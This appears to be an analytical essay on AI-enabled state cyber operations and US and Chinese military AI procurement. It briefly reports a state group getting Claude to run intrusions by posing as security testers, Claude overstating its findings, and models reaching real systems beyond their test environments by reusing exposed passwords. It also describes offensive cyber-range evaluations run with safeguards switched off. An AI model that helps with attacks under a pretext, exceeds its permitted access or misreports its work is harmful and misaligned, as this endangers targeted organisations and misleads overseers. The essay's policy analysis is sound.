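In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected and stopped the campaign. The group got Claude to carry out the attacks by presenting them as a security firm's tests of its clients' defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People chose the targets and approved the important steps.

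The group probably gained less capacity than the agent's share of the work suggests. If an agent does 80% of the work, the same staff can run five times as many operations, and at 90% they can run ten times as many. But these percentages describe the share of tasks, and the tasks left to people may have been the slow and difficult ones. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. The group got into only a small number of its targets.

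Most of the tools were ordinary and free for anyone to download. Claude did the work of using them on many targets at once, as one would expect of an early agent from the cost formula. The campaign also shows that a state service was willing to rely on a foreign company's commercial model, even though the company could monitor its activity and cut off its access.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, according to the company's account, reproduced in part in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (2026). The oldest was a flaw that human experts had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

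An attacker who finds a flaw also needs a reliable way to use it, known as an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this second step worried Anthropic most. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into partial exploits and combine those into a complete attack, which the paper calls a step change from earlier models.

AISI independently tested Mythos Preview. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. The range represents a small, weakly defended company, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 on average. The Decoder's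 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the range too, and that the range had no active defences.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first so that they could repair their products before attackers had an equally good model. Its partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure the world's most critical software, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

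### Zero Energy

AI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, in one round of testing. The institute had spent five months on the range, a simulated company network that follows many recommended practices for cyber defence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range contained no deliberately planted way to break in, so the models had to find a route that the designers did not know existed.

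OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost and time of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

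The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with attacks, so members of the public would not get the same results. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The missing safeguards matter little for conflict between states, because a state with its own copy of a model would switch them off too. The lack of a security team matters a great deal, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed in a monitored network.

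Twelve successes out of twelve are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in twenty, and all twelve attempts were on one network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include active defenders, because cyber ranges of passive, vulnerable machines are nearly too easy.

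These models still fail against the hardest targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, up from Sol's 14% and 17%, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can either create working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition, and Irregular's results are a reason for some caution about the first.

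AISI tracks progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since beaten that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months means growing almost sixfold in a year.

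### What states have done since August 2026

There is much less public evidence of AI use in state intrusions than in tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software frameworks, originally written for security testing, that connect a model to hacking tools and keep it working towards a goal. The most prominent is currently Artex, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Attackers reportedly also used Artex to breach the European Commission in October, but Martin does not attribute that breach to a state.

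The claim that state groups now use AI agents for intrusions has official support, but there are no good public figures on how often they do so or how successfully. The NCSC finds current agent frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so states that use agents well would be the least likely to appear in the public record.

The attacks are less sophisticated than Zero Energy suggests. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents' advantages were speed, exhaustive searching and low cost. The NCSC's annual review contains a similar judgement, and its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals.

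Many of the attackers combine a framework with cheap open-weight models, or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. This is an important change from November 2025, because Anthropic could stop the Chinese group that was using its service, but nobody can cut off an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines.

Lennart Maschmeyer's trilemma of speed, intensity and control still seems to apply. AI has made some operations faster, but an agent that is easy to detect gives its user less control over when the victim finds out. An agent that could quickly break into an unfamiliar, monitored network and remain there unnoticed would cast serious doubt on the trilemma, but no published test has shown this yet.

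### When both sides find more flaws

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so the effect of AI depends on what happens when both sides improve together. The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent by an attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance changes with the amount both sides spend, even when they spend equally, so it is not a fixed ratio for a given technology.

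Defence has been compared to a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because attackers can walk round it, so completing the wall makes it far more than twice as useful. Similarly, Germany avoided the Maginot Line in 1940 by invading France through Belgium.

In their model of cyber attack, the wall is a list of flaws. A system contains N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If the defender finds a flaw, it repairs it. The attacker can therefore use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed. If the attacker finds each flaw with chance p and the defender finds and repairs each with chance q, the number left for the attacker is on average

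N × p × (1 − q)

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them, so that p = q. When each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 to use that the defender has missed. When each finds 50%, the attacker has 25, and when each finds 90%, it has 9 again. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later help the defender, because it has found most of the flaws the attacker could use.

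The same figures can also be expressed as effort. A defender who has found half of the flaws has done 25 times as much work as an attacker needs to do to find a single usable one. The ratio falls to nine to one when the defender has found 90% of the flaws, and the effort is equal only at about 99%.

An attacker may need only one flaw. Even if both sides find 99% of the flaws, there is about a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one it can use. A defender who has passed the turning point may therefore still be far from safe.

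Garfinkel and Dafoe's most important simplifying assumptions are that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently and that no new flaws appear. The first is probably too pessimistic for defenders, because two sides that use similar models will tend to find similar flaws. If both found exactly the same flaws, a defender who repaired them promptly would leave the attacker nothing to exploit. The second assumption is too optimistic, because programmers add flaws all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the long run decisively favours defence only if defenders find most of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones appear.

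Nobody knows how many flaws exist, so nobody can say which side of the turning point the world is on. But the share that defenders find must be rising. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in a month. At that time experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

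If defenders found and repaired half of all software flaws, an intelligence service with twenty zero-days in reserve would expect to lose ten of them. It would then have to find replacements in software with fewer flaws, which would give it another reason to want a better AI model than the defenders have.

### Slow patching

In the model, a flaw is gone once the defender repairs it. In practice, every user still has to install the repair, called a patch. Hospitals and power companies often wait months because a bad patch can stop a machine they can't do without, and some equipment never gets patched. Publishing a patch also reveals to attackers where the flaw was.

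To include this delay in the formula, let r be the share of repairs that users install before an attack. The number of usable flaws is then N × p × (1 − q × r). This table again assumes 100 flaws and equally capable sides.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every repair in time | Usable flaws if users install half of them in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
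| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The last column shows no turn in the defender's favour. That turn comes when each side finds a share of 1 ÷ 2r of the flaws, which exceeds 100% whenever r is below one half. So if users install fewer than half of the repairs in time, any improvement in both sides' tools helps the attacker. Even if both sides find the same 90 flaws, the attacker still has 45 when users install half of the repairs in time.

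When a company restricts its best model to defenders, as Anthropic did in April, their head start lasts until attackers have a comparable model. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on its test The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, and by closer to four months in its wider cyber tests. Large software makers can do a lot in that time, but a water company with twenty-year-old controllers probably can't.

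Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Chismon began his argument with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI agent experiment and accept that some things will break, but a defender needs several departments to agree before letting an agent alter a live payment system, and has to answer for the consequences. Better models help much more directly with technical problems than with political ones.

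Defensive use of AI works where one organisation controls the whole system. In a two-week exercise, AISI's staff used frontier models to search its own research platform for badly configured settings, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. They searched a staging copy of the platform, used for testing changes, where a mistake would have done little harm.

For most organisations, then, the most valuable improvement may be faster patching rather than a better model. In the example above, when each side finds 90% of the flaws, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the usable flaws from 49.5 to about 17. Raising the defender's discovery rate to 100% instead reduces them only to 45.

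### General models or narrow tools

The two DARPA contests suggest that narrow hacking tools are not enough for cyber attack and defence. The purpose-built systems of 2016 struggled outside their artificial environment, while the systems of 2025 worked on real software once the teams added general language models. If narrow tools do turn out to be enough, a cyber rivalry could continue for decades without much effect on the rest of AI.

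Developers also attribute AI models' recent hacking skill to general progress. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. AISI, which does not sell models, says that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvement across companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a striking leap on many benchmarks at once, which is consistent with this explanation.

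This makes sense, because a model that can trace why a program fails has learnt most of what it needs to make one fail on purpose. But models learn from text that includes a great deal of writing about security, so a model "not trained on security tasks" may still have encountered the subject. Special training could also still add a lot. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes that developers deliberately build offensive skill so that defenders can predict attacks.

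The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. When the defence contractor Booz Allen ranked models by the cyber threat they posed, adding a cheap piece of software was enough to erase the differences between them, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The attacks the NCSC described also combined a framework with a cheap model. A state can break into badly maintained networks with what is already available. The models that reached real systems by accident during security tests in the summer of 2026 mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

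GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, a well-defended network, but GPT-6 Astra, the same company's next major model, got through in every run it finished. General ability therefore does matter in cyber conflict, but mainly when the target is hard to breach or the attacker must not fail. Armed forces and intelligence services have more such targets than criminals do.

That supports the second link of the prediction but weakens the fourth. If hacking skill comes with better coding, then companies that pay for coding assistants are already funding most of what an intelligence service needs, and the service can buy or copy the result. It would have to pay for development only where its needs differ from those companies' needs. Few civilian customers want a model that can stay hidden in a monitored network for years, or one that understands the control system of a particular foreign power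 station. A state could probably get much of that by training an open-weight model further, as Joshua Saxe expects.

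## How the United States turns military need into budgets and contracts

Before an American commander can get an AI agent, officials have to state the threat, turn it into a requirement, budget for it, get Congress to approve the money and choose a supplier. The need can change or disappear at any of these steps.

Project Maven has gone further through this process than most military AI programmes. In 2017 American drones were filming more video over Iraq and Syria than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon set up Maven to develop software to pick out people and vehicles. Google worked on it, but decided not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised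 the limit to almost $1.3 billion. In 2026, nine years after Maven began, the Pentagon's leaders ordered officials to make it a formal "program of record" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans, which makes it much harder to cancel.

Different people gain at each step.

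| Step | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Intelligence agencies, commanders and security firms describe what a rival can do | Agencies whose work looks more urgent, and firms that sell protection |
| Requirement | A command sets out what it lacks | The command, which may get more staff and a programme to run |
| Budget line | The Pentagon asks for money and Congress decides | The office that controls the money, and lawmakers whose districts get the work |
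| Contract | Officials choose a supplier | The supplier and its investors |
| Fielded system | Units train on the system and build their routines around it | Troops, if it works, and the supplier even if it works badly, because switching is expensive |

All of these people can gain even from a system the military needs, so the table shows only who has a reason to argue for a system.

The requirement step has recently become easier. In August 2025, the Pentagon ordered an end to the formal process that the Joint Chiefs of Staff used to validate most major requirements, which could take two years or more. The change removes that delay, but also a point at which someone outside the sponsoring office had to agree that the need existed.

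### The $102.5 billion request

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, that is 44% more than Congress provided for 2026. The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion through the ordinary annual process and the other $350 billion through a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes out of 100.

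All of the money for "next-generation technology and autonomy" was in the $350 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it into four parts:

| Item | Request | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Buying drones, supporting them and defending against them |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Computing centres and chips, mostly owned by the government |
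| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | Showing quickly what AI can do in several areas, including cyber operations |
| Total | $102.5 billion | |

News reports have given other figures for the AI infrastructure. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" of highly secure data centres, graphics chips and supercomputers. Some accounts mention $4.2 billion. Both sums are parts of the $46.0 billion, as the Pentagon's list of budget lines shows:

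$29.5 billion (equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense) + $4.2 billion (equipment, Defense Information Systems Agency) + $12.3 billion (operations, same agency) = $46.0 billion

Of the three sums, only the $4.2 billion for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, is in a budget line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure". A search of the line titles for that name therefore finds less than a tenth of the total. The $29.5 billion is in a line called "Major Equipment", which also contains $1 billion for a new national security investment fund. Sharing a line probably explains why DefenseScoop describes the fund as part of the AI Arsenal, although the Pentagon counts it under a different heading.

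The infrastructure money matters most to whether military demand will advance AI. The Pentagon wants regional computing centres to support a "strategic training core", which suggests that it intends to train models as well as run them. With its own chips, it could train a large model without renting a company's data centre, which would be a step towards the government weapons programme that Alex Ray feared. But "training" could equally mean adapting an existing open-weight model to classified data, which takes far less computing. The Pentagon doesn't say which it means, or how much of the $46.0 billion the core would get. Some of the rest would pay for centres next to regional military headquarters and for computers in containers that troops can move, and both seem meant more for running models than for training them.

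The Pentagon justifies the purchase by saying that its offices have been buying graphics chips separately, as needs arose, and that this is wasteful. This is a fairly ordinary business reason, which a bank with too many small data centres might also give.

Very little of the $102.5 billion is openly for cyber conflict. The Pentagon mentions cyber operations only once in the four items, as one of four uses for the $0.5 billion of pace-setting money. Even all of that money would be only about 0.5% of the total. The classified $2.4 billion may include more, and cyber units could use the new computing centres. Still, the Pentagon justified the largest item by citing lessons about drones from recent wars. Most of the drone money would go on hardware, bases, supplies and people, while $4.5 billion, or about 8%, would go on the software and testing that let drones work together. So if this request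 had become law, it would have been a better example of drone warfare driving military spending than of cyber conflict driving AI.

### What Congress has done with it

Congress had not enacted the $350 billion, or any of the $102.5 billion within it, by 8 December 2026.

The plan faced resistance from senior Senate Republicans from the start. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) reported in May that the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had already left extra defence money out of a reconciliation bill for 2026. Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican in charge of defence appropriations in the Senate, wanted to use the regular process instead. The bill became law in June with about $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security and nothing for defence, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the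 Supplemental Request*. That month McConnell said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill, according to the headline of ExchangeMonitor's *McConnell* (2026).

In July the House passed a budget blueprint that allowed for $60 billion of extra defence spending, about a sixth of what the Pentagon had asked for. The Senate postponed its vote on a version with the same figure. Republicans hoped to use the money mainly for items in the White House's June request for Iran war funding.

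The Pentagon seems to have had no backup plan at first. A lawmaker asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would fund the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the drone effort, if the bill stalled. Hegseth offered no alternative, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*. By September the department's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, was discussing moving the most urgent items into the ordinary budget and delaying others until 2028. He told Breaking Defense that this would mean cuts elsewhere (*With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress*, 2026). A general working on the drone programme worried that it would lose momentum if it got no money.

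The Republicans then lost both houses in the November elections, and the Democrats will take control in January. Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, reports that House Republicans thought a last attempt at the $350 billion had no chance of passing without spending cuts. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation an option. The Democrat expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee has talked about capping defence spending at $1 trillion, according to McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*.

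*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, shows that the committee moved nearly $69 billion of the items requested through reconciliation into ordinary funding. About $40.6 billion of this is for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $3 billion for the drone group. Those four items total almost $59 billion, which leaves about $10 billion for everything else. Even if the committee had given all of that to AI infrastructure, the Pentagon would have got less than a quarter of the $46.0 billion it wanted. The drone group's $3 billion is under 6% of its request.

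This bill isn't law either. The government has been running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, and on 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released another. The new measure would fund the legislature, military construction and veterans' affairs for the full year, but not the rest of the Pentagon (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The Pentagon generally can't start new programmes under a stopgap, so a delay hurts new AI projects more than it hurts an existing missile line.

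Money that Congress has approved can also take a long time to reach suppliers. Congress gave defence about $157 billion through reconciliation in July 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts or other uses, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee used this to argue for steady annual budgets, which would also give it more control. Its complaint still has some merit, because a company considering building a factory or data centre for the military wants to know that funding will continue beyond next year.

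The Pentagon also put most of Golden Dome, one of the president's favourite projects, in the riskier bill, so AI's placement there doesn't show that the Pentagon didn't care about AI. According to CSIS, the administration chose reconciliation partly to avoid giving Democrats matching increases in civilian spending. The Senate committee's choices are better evidence of priorities. When it could preserve only about a fifth of the $350 billion, it chose mostly weapons that existing production lines could make.

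### What the military has bought from AI companies

The Pentagon had signed contracts with the leading AI companies before it made this request. In June 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI for prototypes of "frontier AI" for combat and office work, and in July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company put on military use.

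The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but a ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend. It committed just under $2 million to OpenAI when it signed. The agreements covered adapting the companies' models to military work, not training a new generation of models.

GenAI.mil, the portal through which Pentagon staff use AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon then added models from xAI and OpenAI, and more than a million people had used the portal by February 2026. They use it largely to draft documents, summarise reports and do research, as office workers elsewhere do. AI companies welcome such a large customer, but this kind of use gives them little reason to build anything they weren't already building.

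The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 follows the same pattern. Hegseth told officials to arrange for the newest models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying them. This makes spin-on official policy, since it relies on companies to keep releasing better models to the public and treats faster adoption as the military's job. The rule would be less useful if the department expected to order its own frontier models.

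Public contracts for cyber operations are smaller. The reconciliation law of July 2025 included $250 million for US Cyber Command's work on AI and $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific. In November 2025 *Forbes* reported that Twenty, a start-up in Virginia, had a contract with Cyber Command worth up to $12.6 million to automate offensive operations. Its job advertisements mentioned CrewAI, a free framework for coordinating AI agents, so Twenty seems to build software around models that others have trained, as did the Chinese group that used Claude.

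A larger programme could be hidden, because the National Security Agency doesn't publish its contracts for hacking tools and the Pentagon hasn't described the work behind the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence. CSIS also notes that about 70% of the $350 billion was for department-wide accounts, many run by the Secretary's own office, with little public detail about planned spending. That gives the office a lot of freedom and makes its purchases harder for Congress to check.

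### Army Cyber Command's agents

Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people, is the clearest public example of cyber conflict creating demand for AI. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and carries out cyber operations for it, set up the task force in April 2026 under a colonel. The team began with AI agents for a few jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October it had "mapped out" agents for all the roles in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that hunts for intruders and normally has about 39 people. This account comes from the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

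Each agent first practises in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can't harm a real network. People then check and retrain it, and gradually let it work on the Army's part of the military network. Eubank compared the agents to new human operators who may do only basic tasks. He said that none had strayed outside its limits so far, and that the command would gradually loosen those limits as the agents improved. No outsider has yet tested the agents' skill or good behaviour, so both claims depend on the word of Eubank, who runs the programme.

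The Army is also buying agents from companies through Project Griffin, which is meant to produce a whole set of them to defend its networks. More than 100 companies or teams sent in proposals, the Army cut the list to ten and then to two, and in October it was about to announce the winners. So many proposals for two awards suggests that suppliers are much keener to sell than the Army is to buy. The project also shows how fast a requirement can become a contract when the technology already exists. The Army was choosing winners within months of describing the project to industry, whereas Maven moved much more slowly.

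The Army wants agents because it is short of skilled workers and because attackers who use AI move quickly. In November 2025 the Pentagon also approved a plan to recruit cyber specialists more carefully, train them better and keep them in their jobs for longer. Such reforms are slow, which makes agents more attractive.

Task Force Lexington fits the first three steps of the prediction quite well. Officers point to adversaries who use AI, conclude that they need agents, and get funding. But the task force is mostly building tools and rules around models. If the agents prove too weak for the job, the Army might start paying for better models, though it could also wait a few months for the next commercial release.

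### A new name for the Pentagon's AI office

The office that buys much of this technology was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until the autumn of 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so the new name could easily lead readers to think that the Pentagon has started a programme to build one.

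An executive order that President Trump issued in September tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in job titles, reports and websites. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that its existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. According to Vincent, the new wording doesn't alter existing AI regulation or represent a new technical milestone.

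The office became less open. Its earlier website named more of its officials, but by late November the new one listed only Stanley and his deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Army colonel who had been running the Maven programme no longer did so, and that several other senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven. Outsiders know less than a year ago about who is responsible for the military's main AI system as it becomes a permanent programme.

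The name may still have some effect. A budget officer might find it harder to cut something called super intelligence, and a Chinese official may see the new name without reading the executive order behind it. So far, though, the renaming is not evidence that the United States is building more capable AI.

### Does the money follow the threat or the suppliers?

Eisenhower's argument about the arms industry also applies to AI. Companies that sell AI warn about AI-enabled attacks, officials who hear the warnings ask for money, and the companies receive some of it. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it.

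These facts show that suppliers have access and a motive, but not that they changed what the government bought. Testing that requires cases where the purchase that best meets the threat differs from the one that most benefits suppliers.

Missile interceptors don't show whether military need or contractor profit drives spending, because both favor buying more. Liang cites a CSIS estimate that the Army had used between 190 and 290 of its 360 THAAD interceptors by late April 2026, mostly because of the war with Iran. The Pentagon asked for 857 more, which will replenish a depleted stockpile and make Lockheed Martin a lot of money.

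The Senate committee added $1.4 billion for eight C-130J transport planes for the Air National Guard. Congress has been adding C-130s to defence budgets for decades, often when the Air Force had not asked for them. It is hard to connect these eight with a particular threat, but they please Guard units and factory workers in many states. Supplier and local interests clearly influence some of the budget, and established arms makers seem to be better at influencing it than AI companies are. In 2026 the committee put munitions ahead of AI infrastructure, even though the request for AI infrastructure was huge and some of the richest companies in the world stood to gain from it.

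In cyber defence, the purchases Washington has favoured differ considerably from those that would reduce the threat. Software vendors, for example, have an obvious reason to resist the liability rules that Ferren and colleagues recommend. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps power and water companies keep out intruders such as Volt Typhoon, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. A government responding only to the threat would probably not have cut CISA while requesting $46.0 billion for military computing. Supplier influence is only one possible explanation, since the administration also had political quarrels with CISA and wanted a smaller civilian workforce generally. Still, the two decisions together show that spending can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with Chinese hackers.

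### A contractor that measures the threat

Booz Allen, the contractor whose threat ranking was upset by a cheap piece of software, is a good example of the supplier argument. It gets about 98% of its revenue from the US government and sells cyber defence, including AI tools. It also publishes the Cyber Weapon Index, which rates AI models by the danger they pose in cyber attacks, so it can sell defences to customers who are alarmed by its own ratings.

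Booz Allen's business is largely to build software around models and connect it to government systems. If the index shows that the best models are far more dangerous than the rest, the government needs protection against those models, and if it shows that an inexpensive add-on makes the weaker models equally dangerous, the government needs protection against nearly all of them. The index can still be accurate, but because either result gives Booz Allen something to sell, its publication is weak evidence that the government needs to buy anything.

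This looks much like the "unsought" influence Eisenhower described. The company chooses to study a danger it knows about and can address. Nobody pays it to find out whether a water company would be safer if it changed its default passwords, so there is no polished index of that risk.

The best reply is that the AI Security Institute's tests, the National Cyber Security Centre's warnings and the American findings on Volt Typhoon all confirm the threat, and all come from government bodies that earn nothing when the Pentagon buys an AI agent.

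Government agencies aren't completely disinterested, because they also get more money and attention when people worry about their subject. But the National Cyber Security Centre added that ordinary security measures would have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, which an agency trying to frighten ministers into spending probably wouldn't have said. That statement makes its warning more believable and expensive remedies harder to justify.

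The reply therefore rebuts the claim that contractors invented the threat, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon has asked for the right amount or the right things. The Soviet Union did have missiles in 1960, but American claims of a "missile gap" were still wrong about how many. No independent body has published an estimate of how much government-owned computing, if any, American cyber defence needs.

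On the public evidence, the threat explains why the military wants AI for cyber operations, and suppliers have probably influenced what it buys more than whether it buys. Neither explains the final sums very well, because Congress has so far refused most of the money for other reasons, such as debt, procedure and an election. The 2028 budget should be more informative, because it may force the Pentagon to choose. The Pentagon asked for its AI infrastructure in 2026 on top of everything else it wanted. If Democrats hold the Pentagon to $1 trillion, it will have to give up ships or aircraft to pay for a training core, and shipbuilders or aircraft makers will object.

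## How China and other states turn military need into AI

When Google's employees objected to Project Maven, the company let its Pentagon contract lapse. A Chinese company would find it much harder to drop such a contract, because Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services and official policy is for civilian industry to serve the armed forces. China therefore has a reputation for turning every civilian advance into a military one. Researchers can check part of that reputation against the army's purchasing records, a leak from a hacking contractor and a rule on software vulnerabilities.

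### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion grew out of an older one, begun by Deng Xiaoping in 1978, that encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two aims. The policy is meant to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on the whole civilian economy, and to have private firms compete with the inefficient state arms makers. Officials have used the term less in recent years, for reasons outsiders don't know, but the aims seem unchanged.

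China calls its military's adoption of AI "intelligentization". Xi told the 2017 party congress that the PLA must speed it up, according to Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026).

The PLA does much of its ordinary buying in public. A military unit posts a request for proposals online, companies and universities bid, and the unit announces a winner. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The units wanted software to find American ships and submarines, to make and detect deepfakes, and to help commanders make decisions. The PLA values decision software partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers.

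The requests are surprisingly open about sensitive purposes, probably because a unit seeking bids from unfamiliar firms has to tell them what it needs. But they only describe what the units want, which may not have been built. Reuters reviewed similar tenders and patents and could not establish whether anyone had built all the products in them.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts

Award notices are better evidence because they name a supplier. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 of them from 2023 and 2024 and looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. They define "nontraditional vendors" as companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned.

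| Type of supplier | Disclosed value of contracts | Share of that value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

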